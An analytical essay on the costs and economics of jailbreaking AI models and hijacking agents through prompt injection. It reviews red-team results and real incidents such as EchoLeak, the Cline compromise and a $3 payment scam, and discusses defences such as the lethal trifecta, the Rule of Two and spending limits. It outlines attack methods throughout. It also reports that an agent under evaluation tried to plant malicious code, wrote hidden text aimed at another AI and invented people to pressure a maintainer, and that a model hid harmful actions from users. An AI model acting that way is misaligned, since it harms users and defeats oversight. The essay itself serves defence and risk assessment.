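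Wu and Xiang (2025) tested versions of DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Phi in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* and found that smaller open models can benefit too. But longer reasoning consistently made models less robust if the attacker could see it. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, but Wu and Xiang warn that attackers can sometimes extract it, and that models that use tools while reasoning may be vulnerable even when it stays hidden.

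Extra reasoning may also give more protection to models already trained against attacks, which need it less. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. This could help explain why thinking protected Sonnet 5 against the stronger Shade attacker but didn't protect Opus 5, which is less robust, although handovers to Opus 4.8 complicate that comparison.

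Extra reasoning is an expensive defence if every request gets it because, unlike training against attacks, it raises the overhead on each run.

### The price of an automated jailbreak

The nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak on four leading models, using the same toolkit for each (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The toolkit automatically combined known techniques, and FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

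| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, or $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

These prices are for an attacker who already has the toolkit but has little expertise. Building the toolkit would add to F, and an expert could do better with the same budget. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks on some models about tenfold.

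A jailbreak that works on one request is easier to find than a universal one, even on Claude. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used small open models to attack three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

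| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that revises its prompts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The search, in which a free model rewrites its own prompts, still succeeded once every 11 to 20 attacks, though each attack could involve several messages. Fixed disguises, which are old tricks that anyone can copy, now rarely work against these models. They needed about 590 attempts per success against Opus 4.8 and 2,760 against Fable 5.

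Against both Fable models, about half of the successful searches worked at the first step, so further revision brought diminishing returns. But GPT-Red kept improving with more computing power, possibly because OpenAI had trained it to learn from a target's replies. Franco's attackers had no such training.

Fable 5.1 did worse than the older Fable 5, but Franco had also switched to a newer attacking model. Refusals also affect the comparison, since Fable 5 answered only 56% of attacks, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the searches that got an answer, the success rates were much closer, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. For persuasion, the gap remained large (0.7% and 9.5%), so Franco trusts the direction of the change more than its size. Fable 5.1 had resisted Gray Swan's prompt injections better than Fable 5, so a new release can be harder to hijack but easier to jailbreak.

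Automated attacks aren't always cheap. Franco ran out of credit during the first try of another kind of iterative attack on Fable 5.1 and abandoned it because of the cost.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, but some of them now take longer to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes of expert time for the first system and more than seven hours for the second. The testers used a publicly known weakness to break the first system but needed a new attack for the second.

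| System tested | Domain | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder, which adds that AISI could not verify how well OpenAI's final fixes worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, and that these seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Unlike a criminal, AISI's testers could see the exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked.

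The experts hired to test *Render Before Reading* cost $139 an hour. At that rate, 10 minutes of work costs $23 and seven hours costs $973, about forty times as much. Even $973 is a small fraction of the $30,000 in labour that an ordinary software exploit cost before AI. These figures leave out the years the experts spent learning the work and the tools they had already built.

We can't tell from the table whether progress stalled in 2026, because the earlier tests were in biology and the later ones in cybersecurity. The time needed to jailbreak a model can differ greatly by subject. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that it took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found open models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

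AISI's tools have also improved. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team used its own algorithm to send one system thousands of prompts until the system answered a dangerous request it had previously refused. If better tools save the experts time, a system that still takes six hours to break may be considerably stronger than one that took six hours a year earlier. Counting only expert hours also leaves out the cost of running those prompts.

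### Who gains more from automated attackers

A developer can run its own attacker against a new model before anyone outside has access to it. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red and its precursors for each new model after GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company also used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the Atlas browser agent, so it could fix them before criminals could use them.

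OpenAI has reported substantial gains in its models' resistance to attack, based on its own tests. On its hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell almost fivefold.

Developers can also outspend most attackers. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. The model completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the best jailbreak OpenAI found, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

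AISI's experts still found universal jailbreaks, often within hours. They had extra access, so the comparison isn't like for like, but their success shows that a very large automated search can miss attacks that people find. At $139 an hour, the $14,000 that FAR.AI estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol would pay for about 100 hours of expert work, far longer than AISI often needed with its extra access. FAR.AI's figure is therefore the price of searching with one particular toolkit, and a skilled attacker might spend much less.

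So far, automated attackers seem to have helped the best-funded developers more than the people attacking their models. These developers can train on what their automated attackers find, and keep the strongest ones to themselves. Companies that invest less in safeguards don't get this benefit, while people can use the same cheap tools to attack all of them. Someone who needs a particular model has to pay whatever it costs to break, but someone who only wants a harmful answer can choose the weakest capable model, which in July 2026 meant spending $58 or less on Grok 4.5.

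## What have real attackers done so far?

There is little public evidence that criminals constantly attack AI systems, even though attacks on some systems cost less than $100. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report by the email security company Proofpoint, found that most writing about prompt injection still came from research and speculation. News stories often don't distinguish between a researcher showing that an attack works, a stranger trying one, and a victim losing something.

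### Demonstrations by researchers

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider without an account could steal data by sending a single email, and the victim did not have to click anything. But the email had to get past a series of protections, including Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections. It took specialists to work out what the email should contain, even though sending it cost almost nothing.

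Aim Security, the company that found the EchoLeak flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft needed nearly five months to fix it, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*. Microsoft first tried and failed to block EchoLeak's routes through the affected apps. It had a fix ready by April, but its engineers found more flaws in May. The final fix reached every customer automatically.

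Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) also lists exploitation as "none", but the US cybersecurity agency CISA made that entry three days after the flaw became public, so it doesn't cover any exploitation discovered later.

Within about ten days in July 2026, four research teams published ways to break AI agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents them as examples of the same flaw, but only one was an attack in plain language, an email that plants a false memory in an assistant. The others were a forged click, poisoned training data and a study of the connectors that link agents to other services. All four were research, so they are evidence of possible harm rather than actual losses.

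An older laboratory attack planted false memories in AI agents more than 95% of the time and then achieved its aim more than 70% of the time, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. But the models were small or old, and the conditions were idealised.

The forged click affected Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Manifold Security found the flaw and showed that another browser extension could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. An attacker would need control of an extension the victim had installed, so this was closer to an ordinary software flaw. Anthropic had restricted a related route in May, but The Hacker News (2026) reported that the flaw was still unpatched on 14 July. By default the user had to approve the task first, but that is weak protection if users behave like the paid testers in an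 Anthropic experiment. Only about one in seven of those testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

In August the security company Zenity demonstrated plain-language attacks on five AI browsers. According to Notebookcheck, the attack on Claude in Chrome needed one prepared email and a user who asked for a summary of the inbox. The researchers copied the contents of the user's Gmail account, gave themselves access to the whole Google Drive, and took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting.

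Almost none of the older attacks that Anthropic replayed in July worked on browser agents with auto mode on. Zenity's result can also be right, because Zenity needed only one attack to work, however many drafts failed.

Many companies are slow to fix such flaws. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of attacks on AI products. Willison wrote in *The Summer of Johann* that an "alarming number" of the companies had not fixed the flaws within the 90 or 120 days Rehberger gave them before making the details public.

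### Attempts on the open web

In April 2026, Google published a survey of prompt injections on public web pages, using Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2 to 3 billion pages each month. Google searched the pages for known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the purpose of each suspicious passage, and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless text about prompt injection, such as research papers and security articles.

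Most of the real injections were not crimes. Some were pranks that changed an assistant's tone, and others told AI systems how to summarise the page or asked them to stay away. Businesses also used them to get assistants to recommend their products. Google found a small number that tried to steal data or delete files, but most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It saw few signs of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

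The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, it would triple in a year, but this is a projection from only two data points. Google gave no counts with the percentage, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The survey also missed unusual wordings, most social media and pages behind a login. A web archive doesn't include email, which is how an attacker would have delivered EchoLeak.

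Unit 42 (2026), the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found injections on live websites. It documented 22 techniques, according to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, though the number of techniques is little guide to the number of victims. One page was a scam with text meant to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. The scammer takes money from people who later see the advertisement, so the AI system doesn't need to hold any.

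### The $3 payment scam

Scammers have also tried to make agents send money. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in early July 2026, describes a website that posed as documentation for a programming library. The site carried instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence by card or in cryptocurrency. The attacker needed the site to rank well in searches and an agent that could pay without asking for approval. Ten pages of code on GitHub led to this site and others like it. The scam also targeted human programmers.

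Zscaler, a security company, built an agent with no spending limit and tried it with 26 models in a test environment with no real money. Four models paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for agents to treat it as the real one. Two models rated it as legitimate in some conditions, but none did when they could compare it with the real site.

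The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site asked for, so they probably came from something else. Zscaler documented an attempt but no loss. However, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. Anyone who counts incidents from such entries will count this attempt as a theft.

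Two other attempts in 2026 came from an AI agent under evaluation and a cloud company rather than from criminals. In August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that an AI agent it was evaluating had tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. The agent worked out that an AI assistant helped run the project and wrote text for the assistant that humans would not see, according to LMG Security's *AI vs. AI* (2026). It also invented people to pressure the human in charge. In December, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for their operating instructions and local data. The prompts were part of its measures against abuse, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

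### Tools for $150 a month

Proofpoint found criminals advertising tools that write indirect prompt injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month, compared with the $30,000 in labour that an ordinary software exploit cost before AI. If the tools work, they spare an unskilled buyer most of the development cost, F.

It isn't clear that these attacks work. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that an agent would process the hidden text in one of the PDF files as the seller intended. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) noted in November that Proofpoint had not established that the attacks were widely used.

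An advertised price is also poor evidence of what a tool can earn. Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio made this argument about stolen bank details in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009). A criminal who can turn stolen details into money has little reason to sell them cheaply, and a buyer who gets cheated can't complain to the police. Rapid7 finds a similar problem with the "uncensored" chatbots that criminals sell one another, since few people have independently verified what these chatbots can do. The best-known name, WormGPT, stayed in use after its creator shut down the original product in 2023.

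In 2026, Sophos saw more criminals trying to hire AI specialists, including prompt engineers, though only a limited number had added generative AI to their toolkits.

### Attacks that did damage

In February 2026 an intruder published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent, which installed a second AI agent on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. Eight days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had shown that a stranger could hijack the AI system that sorted Cline's problem reports and use it to reach the credentials for publishing new versions. Khan believes that the intruder copied this attack. Cline had fixed the flaw soon after Khan's disclosure, but one exposed credential still worked. The extra software was not malicious in itself, so the damage was much smaller than it could have been. Plain language was only the first step of the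 attack, and the rest required knowledge of how software projects publish releases.

The Binance theft of October 2026 was much larger, but it is doubtful whether it belongs in this category. North Korean hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in an operation that began in June. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports that on 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, a security executive, told the newspaper that the other steps were conventional, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused credentials. Binance has since rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*.

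Segal doesn't make clear whether the hackers tricked the AI tool with text or used it through an account they already controlled. Only the first would be a prose attack. Even if they did trick it, the text alone wouldn't explain the $6.3 billion theft, because the hackers had spent months getting to the point where the tool was useful to them.

### Why a cheap attack can lose money

Ordinary internet crime presents a similar puzzle. Most people neglect their security, yet most of them come to no harm in a given year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley argue that an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average. Some people use their dog's name as a bank password, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

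*Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) puts this into a formula. Suppose an attacker gains G from each target that pays off and loses C on each one that doesn't. If d is the share of targets that would pay off, attacking all of them is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

If each email costs 10 cents and a success brings in $3, more than 3.2% of the emails have to succeed to cover the cost. If a success brings in $1,000, one in 10,000 is enough.

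For a prose attack, d depends on much more than the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of the people who receive an email have an agent that reads it, 10% of those agents can pay without asking, the injection works 1% of the time, and half of the payments are never cancelled. Then d is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 10,000. A red-teamer who tested only the model would estimate the cost at $10 per success. The thief spends $1,000 for each payment that isn't cancelled, and breaks even only if the average payment is about $1,000.

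A web page, by contrast, costs about the same whether ten agents read it or ten million. Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost hardly depends on the number of targets. The $3 scam is scalable, so the scammer needs enough agents to pay to cover the cost of setting it up. If the sites took $2,000 of work, that would be 667 payments.

An attack that takes effort for each victim has to earn much more from each one. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) argues that such attackers need victims who are visibly far richer than average, which rules out nearly everyone. A prompt injection tailored to one company's email assistant is this kind of attack. Most companies may never see one, but a cryptocurrency exchange can expect attackers who will work for months.

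The thief also has to keep the money. Banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer, so Florêncio and Herley concluded in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012) that thieves were short of people willing to receive the stolen money and pass it on in a form nobody could reverse, rather than short of passwords. A thief who hijacks an agent to make a bank transfer has the same problem. Cryptocurrency mostly avoids it, which may be why both campaigns Zscaler found involved cryptocurrency.

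Proofpoint suspects that criminals have stayed with their old methods because deceiving people still works so well. A criminal with a profitable phishing operation gives up a week's income for every week spent learning to deceive AI agents instead.

### The jailbreak tax

Jailbreaking a model can make its answers less useful to the attacker. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured this in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade safely, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke the models. All the jailbreaks they tested got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%, and the loss varied greatly between jailbreaks.

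If a jailbreak preserves only 8% of the correct answers, each correct answer costs 12.5 times as much as an estimate based on the success rate alone. The cost is even higher for someone who can't tell which answers are correct, which is often true of people who need a model's help with chemistry.

The jailbreak tax may not protect newer models. The universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found for GPT-5.6 seemed to leave its abilities intact. A developer therefore can't assume that a jailbroken model will be a poor assistant, and has to measure the tax for each jailbreak.

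### Other reasons why losses may look low

Herley's argument explains why cheap attacks might be rare, but the record would be just as thin if the losses had not happened yet or no one had counted them.

Until recently, few agents were of much use to a thief. Google notes that even hijacked AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably. It expects attacks to grow as systems become more capable and automation makes attacks cheaper. In August 2026, Binance began letting agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on customers' accounts, with no built-in limit on losses, according to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026).

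Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) cites a finding that 98% of the production agents in one assessment could read private data, took in untrusted content and could act on the outside world. If those agents are typical, lack of access can't explain why data thefts look rare, though it might still explain why thefts of money do.

Victims may also not notice an attack. In Gray Swan's Arena, Claude Opus 4.5 hid the harmful action from the user in about a quarter of the cases where it took one. A thief who copies files leaves the originals in place, so nothing is missing. Companies that do notice an attack may keep quiet, particularly if no law requires them to report it.

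These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The attacks don't pay | Attackers hijack bait agents that hold real money, but take less than they spend |
| Few agents are worth attacking | Losses are high per agent that can pay, and total losses grow with the number of such agents |
| Victims don't notice | Searches of old agent logs turn up hijackings that nobody had reported |
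| Victims don't report | Insurers and regulators know of many more cases than the public does |

Public incident counts aren't enough to judge the risk, because they rarely include the number of agents exposed. Ten thefts would be alarming if a thousand agents could make payments but reassuring if ten million could. Cryptocurrency scams can be measured more directly, because a page that asks agents to pay has to give a wallet address, and anyone can look up what that wallet has received. Zscaler did this for one wallet. Checking the wallets on every known page, and counting only payments that match the page's asking price, would give a rough estimate of what these attacks earn.

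## When is it worth deploying an agent that can be attacked this way?

Companies have to decide now whether to deploy agents, although nobody has a reliable figure for what attackers earn by hijacking them. A company can at least work out how much an attacker would have to gain for an attack to be profitable, and how many attacks an agent could face before the losses exceeded the value of the agent's work.

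### When an attack pays

Suppose an attacker reaches m agents, makes one attempt on each, and gains V from each success. As before, F is the cost of developing the attack, c the cost of an attempt and p its chance of success. The attack makes a profit when

m(pV − c) > F

Dividing by mp, the expected number of successes, gives V > F/(mp) + c/p, which means the gain from a success has to exceed the cost per success.

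If we ignore F for now and assume that an attempt costs one cent, the attacker breaks even at a p of 3.1% when a success brings in about $0.32. That p is the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in Gray Swan's July benchmark. The break-even amount rises to $5 at 0.2%, the rate for Claude Opus 5, and to about $14 at 0.07%, the September rate for Claude Fable 5.1. So lowering p from 3.1% to 0.2% would stop someone who hopes to collect $3 from each agent, but it would hardly deter a thief who can take $1,000.

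Development costs mean that the attacker also needs to reach enough agents. The table shows how many, if the attack costs $2,000 to develop.

| Gain per success | p = 3.1% | p = 0.2% | p = 0.07% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 6,700 agents | 200,000 agents | Never pays |
| $100 | 650 agents | 10,500 agents | 33,000 agents |
| $1,000 | 65 agents | 1,000 agents | 2,900 agents |

If each success earns $1,000, the attack pays off at about 2,900 agents, even at the lowest success rate, and a popular product has far more users than that. The "never pays" entry depends on each attempt costing one cent. Someone who plants text on a web page pays almost nothing for each additional agent that reads it. If that cost is zero, an attack that earns $10 per success and works 0.07% of the time pays off once the page reaches about 286,000 agents. Making agents more robust then raises the number the attacker must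 reach, but can't make each attempt lose money.

An attack on a single target can be profitable if the target is rich enough. If a cryptocurrency exchange's agent can move $10 million, an attacker who spends $2,000 developing an attack and tries it once will profit on average if the chance of success is above one in 5,000. Spies and saboteurs may attack even when they expect to lose money, since money isn't their goal.

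### What the deployer stands to lose

For the company that deploys the agent, the expected value per day is

B − D − npK

B is how much more the agent's work is worth per day, after ordinary running costs, than the next best way of doing it. D is the daily cost of safeguards, n is the number of hostile inputs the agent reads per day, and K is the company's loss from each successful attack. K can be much larger than the attacker's gain, V. For example, a thief might sell stolen customer records for $500 and leave the company with $50,000 of legal and repair work.

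Few companies know n. It is easier to calculate how large n could get before the agent stopped being worth running, which is (B − D)/(pK). The table shows this value for three kinds of agent, one of them with and without a spending limit. All the dollar amounts are invented.

| Agent | B − D, per day | K | Hostile inputs at break-even, p = 3.1% | Hostile inputs at break-even, p = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
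| Research assistant that can only read public pages | $20 | $50 | 13 a day | 200 a day |
| Coding agent with access to live systems | $200 | $50,000 | One every 8 days | 2 a day |
| Agent that can pay, no limit | $30 | $5,000 | One every 5 days | 3 a day |
| Agent that can pay up to $100 a day | $20 | $100 | 6 a day | 100 a day |

The coding agent does by far the most valuable work, yet it can tolerate the fewest attacks at the lower success rate. The research assistant can tolerate the most, because a successful attack only spoils a report that someone then spends an hour correcting. The $50 figure for K assumes that someone notices the error. If a company relies on the spoiled report to choose a $1 million supplier, K could be much higher.

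In this example, the spending limit makes the paying agent's work worth $10 less a day, because a person has to handle the larger bills. When p is 0.2%, the limit also cuts the expected loss from each hostile input from $10 to 20 cents, so it is worth having if the agent reads about one hostile input a day or more. When p is 3.1%, the limit is worth having even if the agent reads only one hostile input every 15 days.

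An average loss can look acceptable even when a single loss would put a small company out of business. The average is also accurate only while p is stable, and p can change overnight when someone finds a text that works on a particular agent. If that text succeeds 60% of the time, each copy the coding agent reads costs an average of $30,000, or 150 days of the agent's net value.

### The lethal trifecta

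A deployer can't retrain a rented model to lower p, but it decides what the agent can access. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Text from a stranger can lead an agent with all three to fetch private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, even when the injection succeeds.

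Each of the three abilities is useful. An assistant needs access to private data to answer questions about the user's own files, and it has to read untrusted content to search the web or deal with mail from strangers. Willison considers the ability to send information out the easiest to restrict without making the system far less useful, since an agent can still read and summarise everything. But the user loses live browsing and automatic replies, and has to do the last step of many tasks by hand.

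People often combine all three parts of the trifecta without noticing. Willison gives the example of a tool that reads email, which gives an agent both the user's private messages and text that anyone can send. The product's developer may have carefully kept these abilities separate, but a user can combine them again by connecting two more tools.

Avoiding the trifecta prevents data theft, but an agent with no access to private data could still do other damage, such as deleting files or spending money.

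### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens Willison's third condition to cover changes as well as messages. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

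An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant.

| Property removed | How the assistant works | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from strangers |
| B | It has no access to sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment | Nearly everything an email assistant is for |
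| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Automatic replies to new contacts |

Removing A is less secure than it sounds, because a friend can forward a hostile message or lose control of an account.

Meta applies the rule to three other agents that resemble those in the earlier table. The research assistant can visit any site and fill in forms, but it runs in an isolated browser where the user isn't logged in to anything, so it can't read articles behind the user's subscriptions. The coding agent can change live systems, but a filter limits it to material from approved authors. It can't look up an answer on a public forum, and people have to review harmless material that the filter blocks. The travel agent reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so it needs confirmation before it books or pays.

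The travel agent's design depends most on the user's attention. An agent that asks once before paying a deposit should get a more careful answer than a coding agent that asks a hundred times a day, but Anthropic's paid testers approved most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning. It also acknowledges that the rule suits some background jobs badly, because asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

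An agent's access can sometimes change partway through a job. For example, it might search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens private files. Any hostile text it picked up can still distort its work, but can't make it send the files anywhere. The drawback is that the agent can't go back and check another web page.

### Lockdown mode

OpenAI offers a similar restriction as a setting called Lockdown Mode. It added the setting to ChatGPT's enterprise plans in February 2026 and began rolling it out to personal accounts in June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). Lockdown Mode mainly restricts the third part of the trifecta. ChatGPT can still read a hostile page, but it has fewer ways to send anything to the page's author.

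OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists many features that the mode disables or limits. Browsing uses only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date. ChatGPT can't use its deep research or agent modes, download files for analysis or show images from the web. Personal users also lose shopping agents and the connection to their finances. In company accounts, administrators choose which connected apps stay available, so the protection depends partly on their choices.

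OpenAI doesn't promise complete protection even with all this switched off. An injection in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and data may still leak through an app that an administrator has allowed. Lockdown mode also doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so turning it on for a company's executives doesn't protect its programmers' agents.

OpenAI considers lockdown mode unnecessary for most users and aims it at people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. This fits the break-even formula, since their data has a high V and they can expect attacks tailored to them. For other users, OpenAI labels some network features "Elevated Risk" and lets them decide whether to use them. Willison (2026) welcomed lockdown mode, but also took it as a sign that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined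 data thief.

Fixed restrictions can have holes too. In July 2026 Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul got Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer, despite fixed limits on which web addresses it could open. Anthropic closed the hole by removing the feature Paul had exploited. Engineers could correct the fault like an ordinary bug because it was in a rule, not in the model's judgement.

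### Limits on money, time and retries

Spending limits reduce both V and K. For coding agents, Willison recommends that any credentials the agent can see belong to accounts outside the live system, with strict spending limits. The agent then can't fix a fault in the live system by itself.

If an attack costs $2,000 to develop and one cent per attempt, each attempt has a 0.2% chance (p) of succeeding, and each success brings in $1,000, the attacker breaks even after trying about 1,000 agents. If each agent can spend at most $50, the attacker has to try about 22,000. Without a spending limit, the developer would have to reduce p to 0.01%, or one success in 10,000 attempts, to have the same effect. The limit has to cover total spending over a period, because a limit on each payment doesn't stop an agent from making the same payment forty times.

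One company's limit won't deter a mass attack, though. If nine agents in ten have a $10 limit and the tenth can pay $1,000, the attacker gains an average of $109 per success. An attacker who can't tell the agents apart will try them all. Companies with the lower limit lose less when an attack succeeds, but their agents read as many hostile inputs as everyone else's.

Making actions reversible also lowers V. If a company holds payments for a day and cancels half of the fraudulent ones, the thief's average gain halves and the attack needs slightly more than twice the reach. But the company then can't use the agent for purchases that have to go through within minutes. A delay also can't undo data theft once the data has left.

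Limiting retries gives an attacker fewer attempts at each agent. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts at GPT-5.6 Sol was about six times as likely to succeed as an attacker with one. A company that cut off a hostile sender after the first attempt would avoid most of that increase, but it has to recognise the attempt, and the attacker can use new addresses or rehearse on another account. Limits on the agent's own retries can also interrupt its work. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks, so a job left running overnight may be waiting for an answer in the morning.

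### Isolation or measured risk?

People who work on these systems disagree about whether such restrictions are necessary once a safeguard has done well in tests. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. In this mode, a classifier approves or blocks an agent's actions. Willison would rather build agents that can't reach anything harmful.

Anthropic can argue that the realistic alternative to a good classifier is much worse. By June 2026, almost half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had set up standing permissions for shell commands, and 62% had at some point turned off the checks or told the agent to stop asking. People who find an agent too restrictive may switch the restrictions off. Testers also approved 800 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, and refused only six that it let through.

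Auto mode users in business accounts also proposed about 25% more code changes, though they may have been busier developers to begin with. If the mode caused a quarter of that difference and the coding agent's work is worth $200 a day, the extra work would be worth about $12 a day, enough to cover one $50,000 loss about every 11 years.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections, using 72 scenarios tried ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Codex's automatic reviewer and 19.03% succeeded with full access. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

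Zero successes in 720 attempts is weaker evidence than it looks. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or about 4% if the ten attempts at each scenario were near-repeats. The attackers also wrote their texts to work against Opus 4.7, an older model. With all approval checks off, the same attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had hardly any successful attacks to stop, and the models themselves mostly explain the zero.

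Johann Rehberger carried out the reported break of auto mode on Opus 5, according to Willison (2026). Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two variants succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger doesn't present these as a general success rate, and 15 runs would be too few to estimate one, but a single attack that usually works is enough for a thief.

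Willison's argument depends on that difference between an average and the best attack anyone can find. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but wants more independent confirmation that it withstands prompt injection. Cutting an agent off from valuable data works whatever p is, so nobody has to predict what attackers will invent.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that has opened a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, so it could not search the user's files. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

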